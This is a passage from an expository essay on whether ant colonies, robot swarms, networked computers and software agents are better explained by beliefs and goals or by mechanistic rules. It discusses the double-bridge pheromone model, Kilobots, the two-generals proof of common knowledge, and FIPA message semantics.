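Here $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of ants that have already crossed on the left and right, which stand in for the amounts of pheromone. The constant $k$ sets how many crossings it takes before the marks have much influence, and $n$ sets how strongly the ants favour the better-marked branch. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle report that simulations fit the experiments very well when $k$ is about 20 and $n$ is about 2.

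Before any ant has crossed, the probability that the next ant goes left is one half. After 10 crossings on the left and 5 on the right, it is $30^2/(30^2+25^2)$, or 0.59. After 60 on the left and 20 on the right, it is $80^2/(80^2+40^2)$, or 0.80.

In the first case, the left branch has had 67 percent of the traffic but gets the next ant with a probability of only 59 percent, so its share tends to fall. In the second case, it has had 75 percent and gets the next ant with a probability of 80 percent, so its share tends to rise. More generally, if $N$ ants have crossed and the left branch's share is above one half by a small amount $d$, the next ant's probability of going left is above one half by about $\frac{nN}{2k+N}\,d$. The lead tends to grow if the fraction is greater than 1, which with these values of $k$ and $n$ happens once more than 40 ants have crossed. With $n=1$ the fraction is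 always less than 1, so an early lead does not tend to grow.

So the rule predicts that the colony will settle on one branch, roughly when it will start to do so, and that over many runs it will choose each branch about equally often. Neither the rule nor an account of what the ants want can predict which branch the colony will choose in a particular run. A colony that simply wanted food would have no reason to abandon one of two equally good branches.

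If the ants left no marks, $L$ and $R$ would stay at zero and every ant would choose at random. The colony therefore makes a choice only because its ants share information, but we can explain that choice just by counting crossings.

### A colony that stays on the longer branch

When one branch is longer, colonies usually end up on the short one. The ants that happen to take the short branch get back to the nest first, so it has more pheromone when the next ants set out, and the same feedback then draws more ants onto it. Talk of goals looks more attractive in this case because the colony behaves as if it had compared the two branches.

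The two accounts make different predictions if the short branch is added late. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) describes 18 experiments in which a colony had only the long branch for the first 30 minutes and then got a second branch half its length. The colony stayed on the long one. This fits the choice rule, because once 500 ants have crossed on the long branch and none on the short one, the next ant has about a 1 in 680 chance of taking the short one. Similarly, colonies of three species that first found weak sugar water kept preferring it after they found a stronger solution.

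Under the choice rule, an occasional ant still takes the short branch. A defender of the goal account who says that the colony doesn't know about this branch would therefore have to add that what the ant finds never spreads to the rest, which the rule already explains.

The trail can be called the colony's memory if that means only that the marks outlast the ants that made them. Pharaoh's ants can detect a trail up to two days after it was laid. But a trail records only how much traffic a path has had, not where the path leads or how long it is. Calling it a belief that the long branch is best would ascribe more than the marks contain. McCarthy's preference for the smaller set of beliefs rules that out.

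### From the colony to the single ant

Researchers chose the values of $k$ and $n$ to fit the behavior of whole colonies, so the fit doesn't establish what an individual ant does. For *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012), Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues filmed ants exploring an empty arena in 12 trials. They estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had passed, and compared these estimates with the ants' movements at about 600,000 moments.

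Pheromone hardly affected the ants' speed, but it affected their direction. On average an ant turned towards the side with more of it, by an angle proportional to

$$\frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are now the amounts within a centimetre ahead on the left and right. This is a form of Weber's law, which holds for many kinds of perception and relates a response to the relative difference between two stimuli. An ant turns as far for 6 units against 2 as for 60 against 20, at least above a threshold below which it probably can't smell the trail.

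Perna and colleagues showed mathematically that this is consistent with the choice rule, even though the rule's exponent of 2 had convinced many biologists that individual ants respond disproportionately to stronger trails. If ants respond in proportion but also stray at random from their preferred direction, the probability of choosing a branch follows the S-shaped curve of the original rule. The colony's choice can therefore be disproportionate even if no individual ant's response is.

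The double-bridge rule thus resembles Hochstein's phenomenological models, which predict a system's behaviour without identifying its parts. Some models go further and leave out individual ants. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes differential equations for the number of ants at each of two feeders. These equations reproduce how ants switch from choosing a feeder at random to forming a single trail as more of them leave the nest, and then to forming two trails once the feeders become crowded.

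Biologists knew that the shape of a fork influences which way ants go, but not whether ants take the shape into account. The robots in *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* could not detect forks. Their program made them wander, with each heading related to the last, and avoid obstacles. Yet they behaved much like Argentine ants at both symmetrical and asymmetrical forks. This removes one reason to think that ants have a representation of forks, though it doesn't prove that they lack one.

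### A thousand robots and a picture

The members of a swarm can also contain something much closer to a goal. In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University programmed 1,024 coin-sized robots, called Kilobots, to arrange themselves into a shape on a table. Robohub's *Thousand robot swarm self assembles into arbitrary shapes* mentions a star, a wrench and the letter K among the shapes. Each robot carried the same program and a picture of the target shape.

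A Kilobot slides along on vibrating motors and signals by reflecting infrared light off the table. It can reach robots within 10 centimetres and estimate their distance, though not their direction. The program combines three behaviours:

1. *Edge-following.* A robot moves along the edge of the group by keeping track of its distance to the robots there.
2. *Gradient formation.* A source robot sends out a number, which increases by one each time a robot passes it on, so every robot learns roughly how many steps it is from the source.
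3. *Localisation.* A robot that can measure its distance to at least three stationary robots with known coordinates, not all in a line, works out its own.

To start the process, a person places four seed robots beside a tightly packed group. Robots on the outside of the group set off at random times and follow the edge until they reach the seeds. Each one then continues around the growing shape, which builds up in layers, until its coordinates lie inside the picture. It stops when it is about to leave the picture or when it comes up against a stationary robot with the same gradient number.

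The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about twelve hours, and the researchers ran 11 more experiments with smaller groups. Every run finished without human help, but the shapes were imperfect. Traffic jams built up behind slow robots. Small errors in the robots' coordinates added up and warped the whole shape. Robots that followed the edge clumsily pushed others out of place, which created sharp corners that caused more collisions. Idealised mathematical models of swarms did not predict these effects. Explaining them requires knowing about the robots' weak motors and noisy distance readings as well as their program. Saying that the swarm wants to make a star explains them even less than the program alone does.

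Individual robots are easier to describe as having beliefs. If a neighbour pushes a settled robot, its stored coordinates become wrong, and we might say it falsely believes it is still where it was. The robot cannot sense the push, but its measured distances to its neighbours change, so it recalculates its position. As with the map entries in the lost-report example, a record and a rule for correcting it are enough to explain the whole episode.

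The picture is harder to dismiss as a goal, since it represents the shape that the robots' movements produce. But each robot uses it only to check whether its own coordinates are inside the outline. Dennett's test with the mouse suggests the experiment of removing a handful of robots from the middle of a finished star. A group with the goal of forming a star would fill the hole. A settled Kilobot stays where it is for the rest of the process, so the hole would remain, and the researchers listed recovery from large-scale damage as future work.

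### A flotilla coordinated by satisfaction

Ants and Kilobots do rather simple things, and someone who favours intentional description could reply that searching a stretch of sea is different. In *Generic Architecture for Multi-AUV Cooperation Based on a Multi-Agent Reactive Organizational Approach*, Carlési, Michel and colleagues (2011) designed a flotilla for such missions that communicates as little as possible. In an earlier design, every vehicle tracked the state of the whole mission and simulated the others when messages stopped. Carlési and colleagues object that this can become very complex as a flotilla grows or includes different kinds of vehicles. The message anticipation proposed for the Idaho fleet could have the same problem.

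In their own design, called REMORAS, each vehicle belongs to groups and has roles in them, such as "cartographer" or "left winger". It broadcasts how well it is doing in each role as a number between −128 and 127, which takes 8 bits, plus labels that identify the sender and recipient. These signals change the receiving vehicles' "motivations", which are weights attached to activities. A module then forms sets of activities that the vehicle can carry out together, with at most one of each type, such as navigation or survival, and selects the set with the highest average motivation.

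If the vehicles used this method in the lost report example, vehicle 2's satisfaction might drop because nobody inspects the object it found. Its signals would then raise the weight that other vehicles give to helping, until one of them leaves the formation. Vehicle 2 would need no record of what vehicle 3 has or hasn't heard. But the helper would still have to find out where the object is, and a number between −128 and 127 can't convey the location.

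The design isn't purely reactive, because at least one vehicle in each group has a database of the other vehicles and a planner that divides the mission into objectives. An objective doesn't specify a method, so assigning one is goal delegation. Carlési and colleagues tested a preliminary version only in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, in which one surface vehicle and three underwater vehicles mapped an area. The two outer vehicles finished their parts after 1,774 and 1,738 seconds. The middle one stopped at 1,908 seconds to act as coordinator, and the mission ended at 2,036 seconds.

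The simulation left out navigation, control and communication problems, and all the vehicles had one another's data from the start. So it provides no evidence that satisfaction signals would work at sea, where messages get lost. It does offer another way to specify a cooperative mission, using weights and roles instead of the beliefs that Horn and colleagues have vehicles attribute to one another. So the task alone doesn't require a description in terms of belief. The REMORAS diagrams also use the labels "motivations" and "intentions", but for numbers and modules.

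### Swarms that learn their behaviour

People wrote the rules for all these robots. A swarm that learns by trial and error has no such list for an observer to read, but its behavior may still be explainable without beliefs and goals. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) examines robots trained on two tasks, assembling a shape together and a chase between predators and prey. It reports that in both tasks the robots implicitly learned "risk fields" and geometric regularities of their surroundings, which served as "desired targets" for their movement. These targets are structures in space that guide motion much as a slope guides water, although the phrase "desired targets" sounds like it describes goals.

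Other recent work also draws on physics. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) considers swarms that travel in a ring, queue to get through a narrow corridor and then form a ring again. It explores whether such sequences can be represented as transitions on a physical field that a model learns. In *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that wood ants and gas particles follow the same statistical principle, maximising entropy (roughly, disorder) under different energy constraints. They add that robot swarms built on this principle can cooperate with very little computation by each robot. A gas, they say, has no collective objective, so whatever makes a colony appear purposeful presumably comes from the constraints. This work doesn't rule out a description in terms of goals, but it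 shows that researchers who lack a readable program have other ways to explain collective behaviour.

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) compares starlings in flight, drones that form the image of a bird, and more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in Chicago. It argues that the process behind a group's behaviour determines whether the group is a swarm, and that an observer's judgement depends on background knowledge as well as on what is visible. The same would apply to goals, since someone watching a film of the drones can't tell whether each one has a goal or only a list of positions.

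They also describe a common view that nobody can predict emergent behaviour except by running the system. If so, observers of swarms would be in the position of McCarthy's Life robots. But we can predict behaviour on the double bridge without running the system or attributing beliefs to the ants, as the calculation of the 40th crossing shows.

### "The colony is looking for food"

Someone might accept all this and still prefer the sentence "the colony is looking for food". It is much shorter than the choice rule, and it stays true when the rule's numbers change. In one experiment with ants in a corridor, the best-fitting exponent was 4, and other species may need other values. The sentence even covers the trails that Argentine ants make in an empty arena, and it would apply just as well to a swarm of robots that collected food in the same way.

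These are real advantages, whether or not a colony is a single entity that could look for anything. But a functional description has them too: travellers mark their paths, marks attract other travellers, and unused marks fade. That description covers different species of ants, and it also covers computer programs. In Ant System, an algorithm from the early 1990s for finding short routes through a set of cities, the "ants" are repeated passes through a program and the "pheromone" is a number $\tau$ attached to each link between cities. After every round, the program updates that number by

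$$\tau \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\tau + \Delta\tau$$

where $\rho$ is the rate of evaporation and $\Delta\tau$ is the new deposit, which is larger for shorter tours. With $\rho = 0.5$, a value that worked well in tests, less than a thousandth of an old deposit remains after ten rounds. Without evaporation, the poor routes of the first rounds would keep their influence, and the program would perform badly. The functional description explains this as well as the colony trapped on the long branch.

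The sentence about food stays true through so many changes partly because it implies so little. It would be equally true of a species whose foragers ignored one another, even though those foragers would never settle on one of two equal branches. Explaining Grassé's termites by their goals has the same weakness. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz explain that termites build pillars only if there are enough workers, because otherwise the pheromone in the soil pellets disappears before the next worker passes. From "They want to build a pillar", one would expect a group that is too small to build more slowly, but it builds no pillar at all.

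So "the colony is looking for food" is a concise description, but not an indispensable one. In principle, the functional description can replace it, because the functional description captures the pattern that colonies, robots and programs share. In practice, a biologist who can count the ants on each branch doesn't need it either. The person most likely to need it is someone who knows nothing about trails and wonders where the ants in the kitchen will turn up next. Even that person could instead predict from where ants have turned up before, which Andrews calls inductive prediction.

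## Computers that must agree over an unreliable channel

Engineers who design computer networks find it hard to avoid talking about what computers know. For example, they say that once the sender has received an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can delete its copy. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) observed that formal proofs about networks nevertheless avoided the word "know", and they defined it precisely enough to use in a proof. They used this definition to show that no program can guarantee that two computers will act together if the messages between them might get lost.

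### Knowledge as what a process cannot rule out

Processes, such as programs on different computers, send one another messages. A *run* is one possible complete history, and the system is the set of all runs that the programs and channels allow. At each moment, every process has a *local state*, which contains the information it can act on. Depending on the application, this may be the contents of its memory or a full record of the messages it has sent and received. The *global state* consists of all the local states and everything else that matters, such as messages still on their way.

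A process knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible global state that looks the same to that process. Write $r_i(t)$ for the local state of process $i$ at time $t$ in run $r$, and $K_i\varphi$ for "$i$ knows $\varphi$". Then

$$K_i\varphi \text{ holds at } (r,t) \iff \varphi \text{ holds at every } (r',t') \text{ with } r'_i(t') = r_i(t)$$

Warehouse robot B has a 1 in its memory cell. If A's messages always arrive at once, the cell holds a 1 only while A is in the corridor, so B knows that the corridor is occupied. If exit messages can get lost, the cell could hold a 1 while the corridor is empty, so B doesn't know that the corridor is occupied, even on a day when every message arrives. Working out what B knows from a log of one afternoon therefore also requires the program and the properties of the radio channel, which determine what else could have happened.

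In this sense, a process can know only what is true, because the actual situation is always one of those that look the same to it. The false belief that the warehouse visitor attributed to B counts here only as a lack of knowledge.

### Everyone knows that everyone knows

For a group $G$, $E_G\varphi$ means that everyone in the group knows $\varphi$. $E_G^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for higher levels. A fact is common knowledge, written $C_G\varphi$, if all the levels hold:

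$$C_G\varphi \equiv E_G\varphi \wedge E_G^2\varphi \wedge E_G^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

So if something is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is. The philosopher David Lewis studied common knowledge in 1969 as a condition for conventions. Drivers can rely on a red light only if they all know what it means, know that the others know, and so on.

The difference between levels can affect what people do. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Every child can see at least one muddy forehead, so they all know that somebody is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. Their father now announces that at least one child is muddy, and asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove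 that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, every child says no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, and Bob reasons the same way about her. The second time, both say yes. The father told the children only what they already knew, but he made it common knowledge. Telling each child separately in secret would not have helped.

Two levels are enough for this puzzle, and $k$ levels are enough for $k$ muddy children. If several processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, all the levels coincide, much as a single map would describe a fleet of vehicles with perfect communication. The levels differ when each processor has its own memory and has to rely on messages.

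### Two generals

No finite number of levels is enough for the coordinated attack problem, which goes back to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Generals A and B are camped on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone loses. Neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. They have made no plans in advance and can communicate only by messenger. The messenger takes an hour to cross the valley, and the enemy may capture him.

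Suppose A proposes an attack at dawn and the messenger happens to get through every time. Let $m$ be the fact that A has made the proposal.

| Latest delivery | What now holds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposal reaches B | $K_B m$ | $K_A K_B m$ |
| B's acknowledgement reaches A | $K_A K_B m$ | $K_B K_A K_B m$ |
| A's acknowledgement of that reaches B | $K_B K_A K_B m$ | $K_A K_B K_A K_B m$ |

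After the first delivery, B knows of the proposal, but A can't tell whether the messenger arrived, so A won't attack. B can work this out and won't attack either. The acknowledgement removes A's doubt, but now B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but its sender can't tell whether the message arrived, so even a thousand deliveries don't give the generals common knowledge.

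This suggests that the generals can't succeed by adding acknowledgements. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that every other scheme fails too. Suppose that some protocol (a fixed set of rules for sending messages and attacking) guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that in some run they do attack. Take a run in which they attack after as few deliveries as possible. There must be at least one delivery, because without any communication they have no plan. Now consider a run that is identical until the last delivery, but in which that message and all later ones are lost. Its sender has received the same messages in both runs and so still attacks. Since the protocol guarantees a joint attack, the other general must attack as well. The generals therefore attack after one delivery fewer, which contradicts the choice of the first run.

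They also give a second proof, in terms of knowledge, which explains the failure better. Whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, each knows that both are attacking, because each would act the same way in any situation that looked the same, and the protocol rules out attacking alone. The same argument applies to this knowledge in turn, so the attack is common knowledge. But if messages can get lost, deliveries cannot create common knowledge. The sender of the last message delivered is in the same local state as if it had been lost. If a fact is common knowledge, the sender knows that it is, so the fact must also be common knowledge in the run in which that message was lost. Removing the deliveries one by one leads to a run with none, in which nobody attacks.

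So the only facts that can become common knowledge are those that would have become common knowledge without any communication. If the generals share a clock, for example, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

Even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too. But the generals can make failure very unlikely. Suppose A sends five messengers and attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger gets through 80 percent of the time, the lower figure for the Idaho vehicles, and losses are independent, A attacks alone with probability $0.2^5$, or about once in 3,000 attempts. Most engineers would accept these odds for most purposes.

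### Delay instead of loss

Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when no message is ever lost. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob a message that has no timestamp and may take any time up to $\varepsilon$ to arrive. Once $\varepsilon$ has passed, Alice knows that Bob has it. Bob can't tell how long it took, so he can't be sure that Alice knows this until $\varepsilon$ after he receives it. The message may have taken the full $\varepsilon$ to reach him, so Alice can't be sure that he has finished waiting until $2\varepsilon$ after she sent it. Every further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another $\varepsilon$. If the delay is at most a millisecond, they have a thousand such levels after a second, but they never have all the levels that common knowledge requires.

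If Alice and Bob share a clock and the message includes the time $t$ she sent it, the fact that she sent it becomes common knowledge at $t+\varepsilon$. The clock helps because a fact must become common knowledge for both of them at once, which requires them to change their local states at exactly the same moment.

Real networks always have some uncertainty about timing. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in them, or even among people, since listeners never take in an announcement at precisely the same instant. Yet distributed databases agree on transactions every day. Fagin and colleagues suggest two ways to resolve this apparent paradox. One is to use a coarser model that leaves out tiny differences in timing. The other is to require less coordination, since the computers in a database usually need only record a transaction within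 a short time of one another. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state of knowledge for this purpose, and another for actions that everyone takes when their own clock shows a given time. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) redefines common knowledge itself, so that arguments that rely on it also work in settings where the traditional kind never arises.

Fagin and colleagues show that if each process has only finitely many possible local states, common knowledge amounts to some finite number of levels of knowledge, yet remains just as unattainable. So common knowledge isn't out of reach simply because it consists of infinitely many facts.

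### Knowing a precondition

Few tasks require a simultaneous attack, but many restrict when an agent may act. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, derives a general result about such restrictions, called the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle. If a condition $\varphi$ must hold whenever agent $i$ performs an action, then $i$ must know that $\varphi$ holds (written $K_i\varphi$) whenever it performs that action. The theorem assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it performs the action. Moses calls such actions "conscious", but the word implies no awareness.

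For example, suppose the warehouse's rule is that B may enter the corridor only if it is empty, and B enters without knowing that it is. By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible situation in which B's local state is the same and A is in the corridor. B's local state determines what it does, so B enters in that situation too and breaks the rule. Any program that always keeps the rule must therefore ensure that B enters only when it knows the corridor is empty.

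The lock described at the start of this report fails the test if messages can get lost. If A's entry message doesn't arrive, B's cell holds a 0 while A is in the corridor, the same value it holds when the corridor is empty. One remedy is to use a single permission that is never duplicated. A robot may enter only while it holds the permission, and may pass it on only from outside the corridor. When B holds the permission, it knows that A isn't inside. If the permission gets lost in transit, both robots wait forever, but they never collide.

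Moses's own example shows how many different mechanisms can satisfy one such condition. Four computers in a row each have a number, and the first has to print the largest of the four and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and its neighbour sends it a message with the number 100. Whether it may now print 100 depends on the protocol:

- If each computer reports only its own number, it may not, since the third computer could have 150.
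- If the computers start from the far end, and each passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the single message is enough.
- If they all start at time 0, every message takes one unit of time, and each computer forwards a number only if it is larger than any it has sent before, the first computer can print 100 at time 3. A larger number would have arrived by then.

In the last case, no message arrives at time 3, and the computer can infer what it needs from that and its clock. But even receiving all four numbers wouldn't be enough if there might be a fifth computer. In all the successful protocols, the first computer knows the largest number when it prints it.

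When several agents have to act, the principle requires them to know certain things about one another. The conditions for acting must be common knowledge if the agents have to act simultaneously, as the generals do. If they must act in a fixed order, and they remember having acted, the third agent must know that the second knows that the first knew of the event that triggered the sequence.

### Knowledge without goals

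This is a better argument for describing machines by what they know than the one Horn and colleagues based on how the machines' designers think, because the principle applies even to an engineer who has never heard of it. But it is much less clear that the argument supports an intentional description in the usual sense.

The definition makes it very easy to count as knowing something. Moses remarks that when a bedside lamp is switched off, its switch knows that the lamp isn't lit, provided that in every possible run the lamp is unlit whenever the switch is off. A process that stores the product of two large primes knows both primes, even if no existing computer could work them out, because the primes are the same in every situation in which it stores that number. Halpern and Moses point out that even a process that had the same view in every situation would know every fact that holds throughout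 the system. McCarthy wanted a good notion of belief to exclude stones, but this definition of knowledge would not exclude them.

The processes need not compute or store any of this knowledge. Their programs only have to respond to the right local states. Moses explains that a designer must therefore get the necessary information to the agent and make sure that the agent detects it. The first can be done without the second. For example, a program that had to print the prime factors would meet the knowledge condition at once but might never finish. Halpern and Moses accept that such cases may need a definition of knowledge that takes computing power into account.

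The theory also does not include goals. The generals in the story want to win, but in the proofs they follow fixed rules, and the requirement that they attack together is part of the task's specification. The theory does not assume that the processes are rational either. The intentional stance predicts an action from beliefs and desires, whereas Moses's principle infers knowledge from an action. If a correctly designed cash machine pays Alice, it knows that she has enough money in her account. But it may know this and still not pay her, for example because it has run out of notes. To predict the payment, one needs to know the machine's program, or at least to assume that the designer made it pay as soon as the conditions allow.

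### Bookkeeping or a shared pattern

One could conclude that talk of knowledge here is only shorthand. *Indistinguishability* (Attiya and Ellen, 2014) equates the state of a process with the knowledge it has about the system. Replacing every $K_i\varphi$ with "$\varphi$ holds in every situation in which $i$ has this local state" leaves all the theorems true. Some computer scientists have worked roughly this way. According to Halpern and Moses, Yemini and Cohen's 1979 proof that the generals can't coordinate compared scenarios and didn't explicitly mention knowledge. Chandy and Misra found step-by-step arguments about chains of messages difficult and error-prone, so they advocated basing proofs on isomorphism, which relates different histories that look the same to a process.

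But a description in terms of knowledge captures something that protocols with quite different mechanisms have in common. *A little knowledge goes a long way* (1987) considers how to send a sequence of items over a channel that may garble or lose them. Engineers had already invented several solutions, including the Alternating Bit protocol, which labels each item with a single bit, and Stenning's protocol, which numbers the items. The paper derives these and others as instances of a single protocol stated in terms of what the sender and receiver know, and proves them all correct in the same way. Explaining each program separately would miss what they share. Dennett's stockbroker example is similar, because the order could have reached the market through countless different movements.

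Thinking about knowledge has also led to new designs. Moses describes how he and two colleagues used the principle to find a protocol for processes that must agree on 0 or 1 even though some may fail. Roughly, a process chooses 0 once it knows that some process started with a 0, and 1 once it knows that no process knows of a starting 0. No other protocol can decide earlier in some cases without deciding later in others.

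The pattern is real, then, and nobody can see it by reading one program. But the bookkeeping view is right that the pattern can be stated without the word "knows", because the translation loses nothing. An explanation still has to compare what happened with what else could have happened, given the same local state. In the terms used for the warehouse, the vocabulary of knowledge is economical rather than indispensable in principle, though it makes explanations much shorter. Without it, even $K_B K_A K_B m$ becomes a statement about every situation that B cannot distinguish from the actual one, every situation that A cannot distinguish from one of those, and every situation that B cannot distinguish from one of those in turn.

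The lost report in the Idaho fleet shows how this can help an engineer. When vehicle 3's status message got lost, vehicle 2 followed the four rules, filled in "inspecting", and stopped repeating its report. Suppose the specification lets vehicle 2 stop only once vehicle 3 has the location. When the status message is missing, vehicle 2's local state is the same whether or not vehicle 3 has the location. So vehicle 2 doesn't know whether vehicle 3 has it, and a better prediction of the missing message can't change this as long as both possibilities remain. The engineer has to make vehicle 2 keep repeating the report until it receives evidence that vehicle 3 has the location, or relax the specification. The engineer can reach this conclusion without assuming anything about what either vehicle wants or whether it is rational.

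## Message languages for software agents

In the proofs about the two generals, a message matters only because its arrival rules out some possibilities. In the 1990s, designers of software agents gave messages a richer meaning because they wanted programs from different companies to trade with and question one another. Some of these designers defined each type of message by what its sender believes and intends. If they were right, communication by definition requires intentional description, because a program without beliefs could not send a message correctly.

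### Messages as actions

The designers of agent message languages started from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee, who changes the state of the game by saying "foul", while a player who says it does not. The theory separates the content of an utterance from the type of act, so the same content can occur in a statement, a question or an order.

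The first widely used language of this kind was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, or KQML, from the early 1990s. It offered act types such as "ask-if", "tell" and "reply", and an envelope with fields for the receiver, the content and the vocabulary. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), KQML was held back partly because its act types had no formal definitions. Projects interpreted them differently, and incompatible dialects spread.

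The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with exact definitions. It ratified its own language in 2000. FIPA (2002) defines 22 message types, nearly all by formulas about beliefs and intentions.

### What the sender of an "inform" must believe

Let $B_i\varphi$ mean that agent $i$ believes $\varphi$, and $U_i\varphi$ that $i$ is unsure about $\varphi$ but thinks it more likely than not. Before $i$ can inform $j$ that $\varphi$, the following must hold:

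$$B_i\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\,(B_j\varphi \vee B_j\neg\varphi \vee U_j\varphi \vee U_j\neg\varphi)$$

The effect that gives an agent a reason to send the message is $B_j\varphi$. Suppose a weather agent informs a farm's agent that it is raining. The definition then comes to three conditions:

1. The weather agent believes that it is raining.
2. It does not believe that the farm's agent already has a view on whether it is raining. It doesn't have to find out, but if it happens to know of such a view, "inform" is the wrong message.
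3. It intends the farm's agent to come to believe that it is raining. This follows from a general rule of the language, that an agent which intends to perform an act also intends the act's effect.

The farm's agent may conclude from the message that the first and third conditions hold. Whether it believes what the message says about the rain depends on how much it trusts the sender.

Two other message types cover the cases that the second condition excludes. The weather agent should "confirm" the rain if it thinks the farm's agent suspects rain but isn't sure, and "disconfirm" a dry day if it thinks the farm's agent believes it will be dry. A program that follows the definitions therefore chooses its message type based on what it thinks the receiver believes.

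The effect of a "request" is that the receiver performs an action. Before sending it, the sender must believe that the receiver would perform the action, and must satisfy any preconditions of the action that concern the sender's own state of mind. FIPA's library of message types adds that the sender must not believe that the receiver already intends to perform the action. In the formal annex, this condition is instead that the sender must believe that the receiver does not have the action as a goal. A sender with no opinion about the receiver's intentions or goals meets the first version and violates the second, though its messages would look the same either way.

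Cohen and Perrault gave an older, different definition of a request in 1979, which Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe in lecture slides. The speaker must want the action done, believe that the hearer can do it, and believe that the hearer believes so too. The only effect is that the hearer becomes aware of the speaker's wish.

FIPA did not require a program to contain anything recognisable as a belief or a goal. A goal could be an explicit item in a data structure or implicit in the "call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java program (the call stack records which routines are currently running). On this reading, a thermostat wired to transmit "inform: too cold" could comply. It believes, in McCarthy's thin sense, that the room is too cold, it has no beliefs about the receiver, and its intention is implicit in the wiring.

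Programmers could also ignore the definitions. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a toolkit for building agents that exchange FIPA messages, did not explicitly take FIPA's semantics into account. The add-on introduces checks, for example that the content of an "inform" is a statement rather than an action. Without it, agents could send each other "inform" and "request" messages with no such check. Presumably the programmers read the labels in their everyday sense and agreed on which reply should follow which message.

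### Whether an outsider can check

In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside a program can tell whether it complies with definitions of this kind. A program that informs another that it is raining could be said to believe this only if "raining" appears in a data structure labelled "beliefs", but most programs have no such structure. Even two programs that store the same beliefs may act differently because the rest of their code differs. Without such a criterion, people can attribute whatever beliefs they like to a program, and compliance depends on what the designer wrote in the documentation. Singh thought this made the standard worthless.

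He also thought that FIPA's conditions suited helpful assistants better than traders. Suppose two agents have agreed on a price of $5, and one of them repeats the figure to close the deal, as people often do. It knows the other already believes the price is $5, so it may not "inform". It may not "confirm" either, because the other is already sure.

In the warehouse, the visitor who couldn't see B's program had the most use for talk of beliefs, whereas Singh gives outsiders' inability to see inside a program as a reason to avoid such talk. The visitor wants to predict B's next move, so a guess about B's beliefs is good enough if B then moves as expected. But companies whose programs trade with one another need a rule that can settle disputes, and a guess about beliefs doesn't help because the other side can simply deny it.

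Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. FIPA conceded that it had not solved the problem of checking conformance. The mental vocabulary may not be the only cause of this problem. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, had already presented a language with a semantics meant to make such checks realistic. According to Agent Communications Vault's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, an unsigned summary of another of his papers, he showed that no algorithm can decide every case under FIPA's semantics, and constructed two alternatives that an algorithm can check, one of which uses a logic of knowledge grounded in the program.

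Halpern and Moses similarly define knowledge by the local states that a program can reach. If "inform" required the sender to know $\varphi$ in their sense, an auditor could check whether the sender met the requirement by examining the code and the properties of the channel. But the auditor would need the code, which a company is unlikely to show its competitors.

Another way to make beliefs checkable is to have everyone use the same programming language. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) acknowledge that speech-act models have serious disadvantages, and give a semantics for messages within one agent-oriented language. If such a language reserves a place for beliefs, an agent believes whatever its program stores there. This makes the definitions precise, but it doesn't help with programs written in other languages, and the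 standard was meant to connect different kinds of program.

### Public commitments and a missing delivery

Singh proposed that a message should get its meaning from the public commitments it creates or changes. The winning bidder at an auction owes the price, whether or not they meant to pay. Likewise, a selling program might have to honour any price it quotes if the buyer accepts in time. Singh's later paper *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* repeats that meanings based on beliefs and intentions suit few applications, because most involve independent agents of different designs. Other researchers developed the idea further. *G2CP* (2026) mentions Yolum and Singh's protocols, which let agents handle exceptions flexibly, and Fornara and Colombetti's account of the life cycle of a commitment.

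A hypothetical purchase shows how the two approaches differ. A restaurant's purchasing program orders 50 boxes of plums from a wholesaler's program, for delivery by noon on Friday, with $200 payable on arrival. The wholesaler's program agrees, but no plums arrive on Friday.

| Event | Meaning in terms of mental states (FIPA) | Meaning in terms of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sends the order | The buyer wants the seller to deliver and does not believe that it already intends to | If the plums arrive on time, the buyer owes $200 |
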